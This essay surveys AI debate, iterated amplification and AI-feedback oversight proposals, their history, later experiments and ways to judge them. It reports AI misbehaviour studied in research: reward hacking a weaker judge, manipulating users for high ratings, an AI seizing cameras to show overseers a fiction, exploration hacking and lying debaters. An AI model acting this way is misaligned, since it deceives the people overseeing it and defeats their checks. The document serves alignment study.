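# Judging alignment proposals made before models could test them: debate, amplification and AI feedback

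## The supervision problem and the models available in 2018

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge without help. Most methods for training AI systems to behave as people want depend on somebody being able to tell good work from bad, which becomes harder as the tasks get more difficult. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers, many of them at the AI company OpenAI, proposed ways to address this. The two best-known proposals are debate and iterated amplification. Debate is a training game in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge and each earns a reward for winning. In iterated amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who answers questions with the help of copies of that model, and the process then repeats with the improved model. Both proposals require models that can reason in ordinary language. No such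 models existed at the time, so for years nobody could test the proposals on the systems and tasks they were meant for.

### Why training on human judgment runs out

Training needs a signal that separates good output from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei sorted these signals by source in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A program can compute the signal for a board game, because the rules determine who won. A person can supply it for driving or labelling photographs, by demonstrating the task or scoring attempts. Neither source is adequate for tasks such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network.

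They considered a city that has two designs for a transit system and wants a model to decide which is better. One could train the model to imitate human verdicts, but those verdicts may be far from the best possible. A sound comparison has to forecast ridership on each route, correct current usage figures for measurement errors, estimate delays, put a value on the disruption from construction, and decide how to weigh savings now against maintenance bills later. One person will struggle to consider all of this at once. One could instead train the model on how well transit systems turn out, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive.

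The usual solution is to use a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and tends to correlate with the desired outcome. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A model that maximises reported satisfaction strongly enough may maintain false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The proxy is a fair guide for judging ordinary behaviour, but strong optimisation leads to behaviour outside that range.

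*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) similarly sorted tasks by what a person can do. People can perform some tasks, and a model can copy them. They can judge others that they cannot perform. For example, hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. In the hardest cases, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to spot unaided, but they might recognise the flaw if somebody pointed it out. Debate and amplification both rest on a similar hope, that someone who cannot judge the whole can judge a part of it, given the right help.

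Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method most exposed to the problem. People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the first model then trains to earn high predicted scores. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces people's judgments with a model's. That makes feedback easier to scale, but the supervising model may be weaker than the model in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider it natural for each generation of models to judge the next as development proceeds.

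The judge is the person or weaker model that decides whether an answer is right or which side of a debate wins. Judges make mistakes, and models learn to exploit them during training. This is called reward hacking, which means gaining reward through errors in the reward signal instead of by doing the task better. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind produced it on mathematics problems, where they could check the judge against an answer key. As they trained a model to satisfy a weaker judge, its reward kept rising while its share of correct answers fell, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the key. Without the key, a developer would have seen only the rising reward and would not have known when to stop training.

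To study this weakness under controlled conditions, researchers use a comparison called consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and no opponent replies. The adviser's answer is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, since the adviser argues for falsehoods when instructed to, whereas a model trained with RLHF may be right more often than not. Judges can do badly in this setup. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, sided with the consultant 72% of the time before it was trained as a judge.

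### The proposals of 2016 to 2018

The name "scalable oversight" goes back to 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues included the problem in the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The main proposals came in quick succession:

- 2016: Paul Christiano sketched early forms of amplification in blog posts, which ask a model to be a useful assistant to the person who trains it.
- 2017: Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human preferences, a method that asks a model to produce behaviour people will prefer when they see it.
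- May 2018: debate asks a model to argue for an answer and to expose the flaws in an opponent's case.
- October 2018: iterated amplification asks a model to answer subquestions well enough that a person can combine the answers into something better than the model's own first attempt.
- November 2018: recursive reward modeling, from Jan Leike and colleagues, asks models to help people evaluate the work of other models.

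Only the 2017 method can work without language, because a person can watch a simulated robot and pick the better of two attempts. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling were motivated by open-ended questions, which require a model that can follow a question, say something relevant about it and stay consistent.

### What language models could do in 2018

Irving and colleagues eventually wanted debates in natural language, but they wrote that "unrestricted dialog models remain far from human performance and even evaluation is difficult". *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's public announcement of the paper, explains that the first experiment used images of handwritten digits because language modeling was not yet good enough for a test in natural language.

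Results from that year support them on performance. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, June 2018) introduced OpenAI's first GPT model, which was trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books. The model beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 language tasks. One of the 12 was RACE, a set of reading questions from middle and high school English exams. GPT answered 59.0% of them correctly, compared with 53.3% for the best earlier system. The paper that introduced the test, *RACE* (2017), puts the human ceiling at 94.5%, the share of questions found valid on inspection. Crowd workers, some of whom were careless, scored 85% on the middle school questions and 70% on the high school ones, while GPT scored 62.9% and 57.4%.

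Even these scores overstate GPT's ability to debate. Radford and colleagues fine-tuned the model separately for each task, training it further on examples of that task alone. On multiple-choice questions, it rated each candidate answer and the highest rating won, so it never had to write a defence of its choice.

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports on a 2018 chatbot competition with 23 entrants. Paid workers made small talk with the finalists for four to six turns and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 4. The winning chatbot averaged 3.11, and human partners averaged 3.48. These ratings measured how pleasant it was to chat about hobbies and jobs, and even the best bots often contradicted themselves within a few turns. One said it was a professional runner and then that it was not very athletic. A system this inconsistent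 could not defend a thesis against an opponent looking for contradictions.

The remark about evaluation holds up even better. One of the contest's automatic scores measured how many words a bot's reply shared with a human reply. The organisers found that answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like" scored 19.6, just ahead of the best entrant's 19.5. The team that led on every automatic measure lost among human raters, apparently because its bot asked too many questions. The organisers discarded ratings from unpaid volunteers because they were so unreliable; one volunteer who typed little except "Bye" gave the bot full marks. Anyone running a language debate in 2018 would have had similar trouble evaluating it. If the judge had reached the wrong answer, nobody could have told whether the idea of debate had failed or the debaters were too poor at using language.

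In June 2018, IBM's Project Debater publicly debated Noa Ovadia, Israel's 2016 national debate champion, on whether to subsidise space exploration. IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* reports that the system gave a four-minute opening, a four-minute rebuttal and a short summary, and that most of the audience thought it had enriched their knowledge more than Ovadia had. But IBM had spent six years building the system for this purpose and took the topic from a curated list. The system drew on an archive of 400 million newspaper articles and Wikipedia pages, and according to Nature Asia, it had yet to win a debate when its builders published a full description in 2021. Though impressive, Project Debater did not give Irving and colleagues a model they could train, because debate as a training method needs one that can take up whatever question its trainers choose and improve by playing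 against itself.

So they settled for digits, and Christiano and colleagues settled for puzzles about graphs and permutations, with a hand-written program in place of the person. Stand-in tests are experiments that use people, toy tasks or weaker models in place of the systems a proposal is meant for. Apart from proofs, these tests were nearly all the evidence available for the next five years.

### From 2018 to 2026

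Language models then improved quickly, and the abilities that debate needs arrived one at a time:

- April 2022: people still wrote the arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers about long stories. Judges who had 90 seconds with a story did no better with the arguments than with quoted snippets alone.
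- November 2023: a general-purpose model held an argument. Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 debate before human judges, who did no better than they did with a GPT-4 consultant. Skilled human debaters got judges to 84% accuracy, against 74% for human consultants.
- February 2024: a model judged arguments to good effect. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate stories that the judge could not read. Model judges reached 76% accuracy, up from 48% with no help, and human judges 88%, up from 60%.
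- September 2024: training worked on a small scale. Arnesen and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to win debates, and the accuracy of its judge rose by 4 percentage points. An attempt the year before had brought no significant gain.
- August 2026: training worked on a large and capable model. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on debate with a weaker model as judge, and found less reward hacking than under plain RLAIF.

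The dates when models became able to argue are less definite than a list suggests, because they depend partly on how hard researchers tried to draw out the skill. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 may have done poorly because it lacked skill at argument and deception, or because their prompt didn't elicit that skill. Three months later, Khan and colleagues got a clear benefit from GPT-4-Turbo, a closely related model, by sampling sixteen versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive.

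Models' ability to judge debates has lagged behind their ability to argue in them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just short of conventional statistical significance. These two models knew most of the answers before the debate began, so they are poor stand-ins for a supervisor who can't answer the questions alone, and the mixed result is weaker evidence against debate than it first appears.

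The frontier models of December 2026 are stronger than any in these experiments. They can argue at length about technical subjects, follow an opponent's reasoning and act as judges, and on many tasks a non-expert already can't check their work. The lack of capable models was a good reason for having no real test in 2018, but it no longer is. Testing is still difficult because researchers need questions with known answers to score a test, which is why Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics, while the proposals are meant for questions like the transit comparison, which have no answer key.

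For about five years, many people found debate and amplification promising, but nobody could properly try them. Other proposals will go through the same stage, and funders, laboratories and regulators will have to decide how much they should rely on a proposal before anyone can test it, and how that should change once someone can.

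## What "foundational" can mean and what evidence each meaning needs

Someone who calls debate or amplification foundational may mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence: that its central claim is true, that later methods developed from it, that researchers now state the problem in terms it established, or that developers use it.

| Meaning | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
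|---|---|---|
| The central claim is true | Capable systems, under the conditions the proposal names, behave as it predicts | The conditions hold and the predicted result does not appear |
| Later methods descend from it | Later researchers took a specific component from it | They found the component independently, or in an older source |
| It set the terms of the problem | Even researchers who reject the proposal pose the problem in its terms | The terms are older than the proposal, or the field has dropped them |
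| Developers use it | A developer trains or checks its released models this way | Developers publish research on it but rely on other methods |

A proposal is often foundational in one of these senses but not in another. Developers use RLHF widely, although it can teach a model to sound truthful when people can't check its answers. The term "scalable oversight" appeared two years before the debate paper, so that paper didn't introduce it, though it may have made other contributions. The Google DeepMind result on reward hacking supports debate's central claim for mathematics problems but doesn't show whether any developer will adopt the method.

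Truth is the hardest of the four to establish, but a proposal that nobody can test yet may still deserve a good deal of work.

### Worth pursuing and worth accepting

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished two ways of appraising a theory. In the context of acceptance, as Fischer explains in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, scientists choose which competing theory to treat "as if it were true". In the context of pursuit, they ask whether an idea deserves further work. Pursuing an idea means stating it more precisely, drawing out its consequences and testing them, which scientists can do without believing it.

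Whitt's *Theory Pursuit* (put online in 2023) describes how, for most of the nineteenth century, many chemists spent their careers developing John Dalton's atomic theory while declining to accept it. They used atoms in their research without committing themselves to the view that atoms exist.

Duerr and Fischer's *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) treats pursuit as an investment under uncertainty. A researcher weighs what a project might teach, and how likely it is to succeed, against the time, effort and money it would take. Analogies and rules of thumb are acceptable grounds for pursuing a theory, though they would be poor grounds for believing it. Rival ideas can also merit pursuit at the same time, whereas acceptance usually means choosing between them. The best investments are valuable whatever the result. From the 1980s, for example, physicists expected the search for the Higgs boson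 to be highly informative whether they found the particle or ruled it out.

If skilled human debaters argue in good faith and the judge still picks wrong answers, researchers learn that debate has a flaw before they pay to train any models. Few alignment experiments can give such early evidence. A debate between the chatbots of 2018 would have taught researchers very little, whatever the result.

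By this standard, debate and amplification were clearly worth pursuing in 2018, because the problem was important, thinking about it took few resources, and there were few competing proposals. But the passage of time and a growing number of papers do not turn a case for pursuing a proposal into a case for accepting it. A funder choosing which project to support needs only the case for pursuit, while a laboratory that wants to release a model because debate revealed no problems needs the case for acceptance, as does a regulator who has to approve the release.

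### Why a prediction made in advance counts for more

Acceptance depends on evidence, and many philosophers think evidence counts for more when somebody predicted it. Imre Lakatos built an account of good science around this idea. He assessed research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims. Each programme also has a belt of auxiliary assumptions around the core, which researchers adjust when a prediction fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something that neither its predecessors nor its rivals predict, and some of those predictions come true. A programme degenerates when its new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing. One of his main examples of success was Halley's comet, which returned when and where Edmond Halley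 had calculated from Newton's theory. His example of degeneration was Marxism, whose defenders, he thought, explained each failed prediction after the event.

The hard core of debate is the claim that competition between debaters helps a weaker judge find the truth. The number of turns, the rules on quotation and the choice of judge belong to the protective belt. When Parrish and colleagues found no benefit in 2022, a defender could fairly blame the format, which gave each side a single turn. Lakatos would allow that move as long as the revised version made a new prediction, for instance that longer exchanges would raise judges' accuracy on questions nobody had tried yet. If defenders only made excuses for each disappointing result, the programme would be degenerating.

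The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher that illustrates why the timing of a prediction can matter. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results before the first flip, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory, and it fits the same evidence. Yet the second person's forecast of heads seems far more believable, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method.

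John Stuart Mill disagreed, saying that successful predictions impressed mainly the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes argued that the timing of a prediction adds nothing in itself. In his view, people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some independent reason for it, and that reason gives the hypothesis its extra weight. Even if Keynes was right, an advance prediction is a useful sign that such a reason exists.

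A machine learning team can try many prompts, judges and sets of questions, then report the combination that worked, which makes the team more like the person who recited the flips. Some later philosophers dropped the requirement that a fact be unknown when the theory appears, and asked only that the theorist did not build the theory to fit that fact. By that test, a debate format tuned on one set of questions earns credit for working on another, even if the answers to the second set have been public for years.

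### Looking for a story in which the plan fails

Researchers have to judge a plan on paper when nobody can run the experiment yet. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote both the debate and amplification papers, set out a demanding way to do this in *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021). It aims to avoid what Christiano calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Christiano proposes a training method and rejects it on finding even one plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or costs too much to compete with less careful methods.

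The essay applies this to training on human feedback. Suppose an AI learns to predict what cameras will show after each action it could take. People score the predicted videos, and the AI chooses the plan whose video should score highest. In time, its model of the world becomes better than theirs. Under some plans, the AI would take control of the cameras through steps people cannot follow, then show them an appealing fiction. Since the fiction scores higher than any real future, the AI picks one of these plans. Christiano thought this fairly likely to happen eventually but far from certain, and he counted the method as a failure because the story was plausible.

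Debate and amplification try to fix this by having AI assistants point out what people missed. Christiano describes how they could fail too. Training finds the AI's model of the world by searching through a huge number of possibilities, and it may be impossible to break that search into pieces for assistants or debaters to check. The model may then make useful predictions about events off camera that no assistant can explain or verify. Developers who refuse to rely on the model fall behind their competitors, while those who rely on it face the camera problem again.

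Working this way has practical advantages. Thinking of one failure is often quicker than working out how a method behaves in practice, and researchers can use simple imaginary cases because the method is supposed to work in those too. A method that passed might also keep working on future systems very unlike today's. Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding such a method.

However, Christiano told the researcher Rohin Shah in the comments that a failure story counts as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. A method can therefore fail this test and still work on every model that anyone builds. Christiano also recalled thinking until mid-2017 that something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes, and concluding by early 2018 that it needed more fundamental additions. The debate and amplification papers both came out after that. Geoffrey Irving, the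 lead author on debate, worried less, partly because Irving wanted a method good enough to work in practice. Irving and Christiano therefore held debate to different standards when they published it together.

Passing the test would not be conclusive either. Christiano did not expect a proof of safety, only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw. Experiments would still have to measure what the argument leaves open, such as whether the safer method needs 1.01 or 101 times the resources of the ordinary one.

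### Four criteria for comparing plans

A year earlier, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, had taken a less severe approach. Evan Hubinger was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, and counted amplification and debate among the "major contenders". The overview puts the same four questions to each proposal:

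- Outer alignment: if a model really did pursue the objective that training rewards, would people like the result?
- Inner alignment: will training produce a model that is in fact trying to achieve that objective, instead of one with some other aim that happens to score well?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford to train a model this way without losing the lead?
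- Performance competitiveness: could the finished system do the work that people want advanced AI to do?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the two competitiveness questions but renames the one about training "implementation competitiveness" to make it easier to remember. Both questions belong on the list because a plan can be completely safe and still useless. Hubinger notes, for example, that doing nothing carries no direct risk but also doesn't change what everyone else builds.

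Debate raises different problems under these criteria. Outer alignment depends on whether honest, helpful advice is the strategy most likely to win, which Hubinger considered very much an open question. Complicated arguments may be harder to defend, whether or not they are true. For inner alignment, Hubinger examined a version in which debaters inspect each other's internal workings for signs of deception. But one debater has to argue for an answer it does not believe, so debate could not work under a simple ban on deception. Training debaters to catch deceptive models also seems to require some deceptive models to practise on.

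The outlook for training competitiveness was mixed. Self-play had worked very well in Go and in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft, but debate, unlike those games, needs a human judge, which makes each round slow and expensive. A model trained to predict the judge's decisions would be cheaper but would add risks. A strong theoretical result supported debate's performance, but it assumed debaters of unlimited strength. Amplification's performance depended on whether people can always split a hard task into easier ones, which might fail for problems that require a flash of insight.

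Nearly all of these verdicts are conditional, and Hubinger did not combine them into a ranking. They are most useful for working out what an experiment has shown. For example, when debate training reduces reward hacking, that result is evidence about outer alignment, but it provides little evidence about whether the trained model has acquired some other aim that would appear only in new circumstances.

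### Plans that avoid the hardest part

A plan can do well on several of these criteria without making progress on the most dangerous problem, and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued in July 2022 that most alignment plans make none. Soares had described that problem in the preceding essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, as a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities at some point begin to extend far beyond anything in its training but its good behaviour does not. Soares compares this with human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people invented birth control once they became capable enough.

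If that is the main danger, a plan has to give some reason why an AI's aims would survive the change. Soares found that at least nine approaches either assumed the problem away or tried to get around it. One of them trains a helper to report what a stronger AI knows. A helper that falls behind can no longer understand the stronger system, but one that keeps up has gone through the same change, so people need a reason to trust it. Soares's list doesn't include debate or amplification, but the same dilemma applies to them. A debater that can expose a very capable opponent must also be very capable, and somebody has to account for its aims. On this view, a plan's elegance and its good results on today's models don't count as progress towards a solution, since Soares did not expect those models to give much advance warning.

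In a long comment on the essay, Christiano replied that the sharp left turn was still a rough intuition, tested little against reality or formal reasoning, and that Soares had not described it concretely enough to show why existing approaches would fail. Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center, was writing down specific ways an AI might gain abilities outside training, such as by running its own search or working out how to think better, and then checking whether a given plan would still work. Some of these cases posed real problems, but Christiano saw none that fundamentally changed the task.

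The reply is persuasive about how to grade plans. A critic who marks a plan down for missing the hard part has to describe that part well enough for others to see whether the plan addresses it. The reply is less persuasive about where the danger lies, because if the hard part is difficult to describe, a group that works only on well-described problems could miss it for years.

Soares's argument is strong against the claim that debate solves alignment, but much weaker against the narrower claim that debate helps a judge reach better answers. Soares did not want people to stop working on plans of this kind. He praises the people who proposed them and welcomes attempts to get around the problem, but complains that hardly anyone was attacking it directly. In Laudan's terms, this is a dispute about how to divide effort among ideas worth pursuing.

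### A threshold stated in advance

Quantum computing is a good example of a proposal made decades before adequate hardware existed. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are very prone to error. Error correction spreads the information in one "logical" qubit across many physical ones, so that the machine can detect and repair faults. But each added qubit can also fail, so it was not obvious that using more physical qubits for each logical one would help.

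The threshold theorem, proved in 1996, showed that reliable quantum computation is possible in principle even with imperfect components. *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) states that a quantum computation can be arbitrarily long and reliable if the error rate of every component is below a fixed threshold. Above the threshold, according to *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), encoding adds more errors than it corrects.

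The theorem's threshold depends on the code, the layout of the qubits and the kind of noise. Early studies of layouts in which qubits interact only with their neighbours put it at about 0.001% or lower, which was a difficult target. A design called the surface code raised it to around 0.75%. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) gave values between 0.502% and 1.140% per operation, depending on the assumptions. Experimenters therefore had a target more than ten years before they reached it.

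*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reported the first surface-code memories to operate below the threshold. A code's size is measured by its distance, roughly the number of separate faults needed to corrupt the stored information undetected. Each time the team increased the distance by two, the logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 ± 0.02. Their largest memory used 101 qubits at distance 7 and had a logical error rate of 0.143% per correction cycle. If the same factor held for ten more steps, to distance 27, the rate would fall to about 0.00007%. Above the threshold, each increase in distance would raise the logical error rate.

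The team also found that rare bursts of correlated errors, which the simple trend leaves out, limited performance in runs of a simpler code up to distance 29. The bursts came about once an hour, or once in three billion cycles.

Because the theorists had stated the condition first, people could interpret failures. If a larger code did worse on hardware with error rates above the threshold, the result matched the theory's prediction. Failure on hardware comfortably below the threshold would have been a serious problem for the theory or its assumptions about noise. Experimenters could also measure how far their hardware was from the threshold, and theorists could try to design codes with higher thresholds that would be easier to meet.

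Alignment proposals rarely come with anything comparable. Debate presumably needs a judge above some level of ability, but nobody has measured that level. A failed debate experiment can therefore always be blamed on a weak judge, and a successful one does not show how much stronger the debaters could become before the judge was no longer good enough.

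## What debate claimed and what each claim needed

Irving and colleagues broke the debate proposal into separate claims in 2018, and some were much easier to test than others. All of them concern one game:

1. Two AI debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. Both may give the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
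5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum, and each debater trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Both debaters can be copies of one model that learns by playing against itself. After training, a developer can stop the game at step 2 and take the model's answer, in the hope that a model trained against an opponent will give answers it can defend.

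The debate game doesn't assign sides as a courtroom or debating society does, so no debater has to argue for something false. A debater also needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

The paper's running example is the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska. The judge can't tell much from this, because there may be a better place. The other debater, Bob, says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

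The judge might have felt ready to decide at several points, since Bali looked best after Bob's first statement and impossible after Alice's reply. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge feels sure, until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns, or until the debaters have no statements left.

A complete answer would compare the beaches, the weather in each month and every other destination. It is like a tree in which each statement branches into all possible replies. The tree quickly becomes too large for anyone to read, but a debate follows only one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each chooses the best available reply at every branch, so the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can't judge a professional's moves in the board game Go but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better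 player.

This works only if the debaters stick to their line of argument. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Penalising somebody for changing their mind would be unreasonable in ordinary conversation, but the game is meant for debaters who open with their best answer.

The example also shows how much the verdict depends on the debaters' skill. If Bob doesn't know about expedited passports, the judge will choose Alaska for a bad reason, and nothing in the exchange will reveal the mistake.

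### The central claim and three further hopes

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs only one contradiction. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might be true for some questions and judges but not others.

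The claim is about lies, not sincere mistakes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer could argue for it as effectively as the opponent argues for the right one. Debate can therefore help a judge learn what the debaters know, but it protects much less against mistakes that both debaters share.

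If the central claim is true, three other things might be true as well:

- **Honest equilibria.** A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The hope is that in every equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.
- **Equilibria that training can find.** Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each improve the score slightly. The hope is that this process gets close to an equilibrium and stays there.
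- **No loss of capability.** The hope is that debaters at equilibrium are about as capable as models trained without any safety measures.

Any of these could fail while the others hold. The game might reward honesty at equilibrium, for example, while training never gets near one.

Seven years later, Irving and several colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, returned to the first two hopes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the evidence a developer would need before relying on debate to argue that an AI system is safe. The developer would have to show that training had come close to an equilibrium and that debaters at equilibrium make few mistakes. The sketch also describes an obstacle called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strong strategy so that training won't reinforce it. A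 debater might never use a counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument for safety in this way.

### What the theorem proves

The paper's main theoretical result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Three classes matter here:

- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Deciding whether a number is prime is one of them.
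- **NP** contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a "yes" in polynomial time if it receives the right hint. Finding the solution to a very large sudoku may be hard, but checking a completed grid is easy.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program with *n* bits of memory can run for about 2^*n* steps before it starts repeating itself, so some of these calculations are enormous. Perfect play in Go, with a limit on the number of turns, is an example.

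Irving and colleagues matched these classes to ways of supervising AI. Tasks a person can do correspond to P, and tasks a person can only judge correspond to NP. Adding an opponent who can reply lets the judge decide questions beyond NP, and each further turn raises the class by one level. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE.

The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that best play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof is only a few lines long because it uses a textbook result. Any yes-or-no question *q* in PSPACE can be rewritten in the form

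∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The answer to the question is yes exactly when Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another move, and so on, until a quick final check called H succeeds. If the answer is no, Bob can always stop her. The judge only has to carry out the final check.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a more concrete picture using logic circuits. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. Suppose Alice claims that a circuit's final output is 0 and Bob claims it is 1. If the last gate is an AND gate, Alice has to point to an input she says is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, Bob, who disagrees, has to point to one of that gate's inputs that he says is 1. They work backwards until they reach a single bit of the original data, which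 the judge can look up. The player who was right about the output always has a correct move available.

The mathematical idea of all-powerful players convincing a limited judge dates back to work on "alternating Turing machines" published in 1981, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The 2018 paper added the suggestion that people could use such a game to supervise AI.

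### Counting primes with a debate

Counting the primes in a large range shows how a debate can replace a long calculation with a short check. There are 82,025 primes from 1 to 1,048,576 (2^20), according to *Number of primes <= 2^n* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026 because she wrongly counted 1 as a prime.

The judge asks Alice for separate counts for the two halves of the range. The true counts are 43,390 in the lower half and 38,635 in the upper half. Alice's counts have to add up to 82,026, so at least one of them must be wrong. Bob says which one, Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. If Alice puts the extra prime in the lower part each time, the debate goes as follows:

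| Halvings so far | Disputed range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 82,026 | 82,025 |
| 1 | 1 to 524,288 | 43,391 | 43,390 |
| 2 | 1 to 262,144 | 23,001 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 131,072 | 12,252 | 12,251 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 19 | 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 only | 1 | 0 |

After 20 halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 1 is prime. The judge checks that one number and Bob wins. The judge has done 20 additions and one primality check instead of testing a million numbers. Bob would have found the error in the same number of steps wherever Alice had hidden it. If Alice had given the right count at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

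### What the theorem assumes

Debate saves the judge work only if the debaters already know the answers. For a range of 2^200 numbers, the judge needs only 200 halvings, but the best counting method that Irving and colleagues knew of would take an honest Alice roughly 2^100 steps. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later identified this as a limitation of the original framework and looked for protocols in which the honest side needs far less computation.

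The theorem assumes a judge that has little time but never makes a mistake. In the prime example, one wrong primality check at the end would reverse the result, however well Bob had argued. The theorem also lets a designer choose a judge suited to the problem, whereas human judges come with their own abilities and prejudices.

Randomness is also a problem for debate. A debate can check a long simulation by repeatedly halving it, as with the primes, but only if each step has one correct outcome. If every step involves some chance, Alice could pick random events that each look plausible but together produce a very unlikely result, and Bob would have no single false step to point to.

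The theorem describes best play, not how training would produce it. Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. The result shows that, in principle, debate can settle questions that a weak judge couldn't answer or check alone. That was a good reason to pursue the idea, but it isn't evidence of how often a person would correctly judge an argument about transit policy.

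### The experiment with handwritten digits

The paper's one machine learning experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained in advance to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It identified 59.4% of digits from six pixels, and a second judge identified 48.2% from four. The researchers then stopped training the judges, because further training on the correct labels would have given them access to the truth that debate is supposed to uncover.

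Both debaters could see the whole image. The researchers assigned one to be honest and the other to lie. Each named a digit, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six. The judge then compared only its scores for the two named digits.

The debaters chose their moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations of the game, rather than trained networks. The search ran 10,000 trials per move and could consult the judge directly to see how each would end. To give the liar the best chance of winning, the researchers played nine games for each image, one for each wrong digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies worked. Because the search is partly random, they averaged the results of three runs for each lie.

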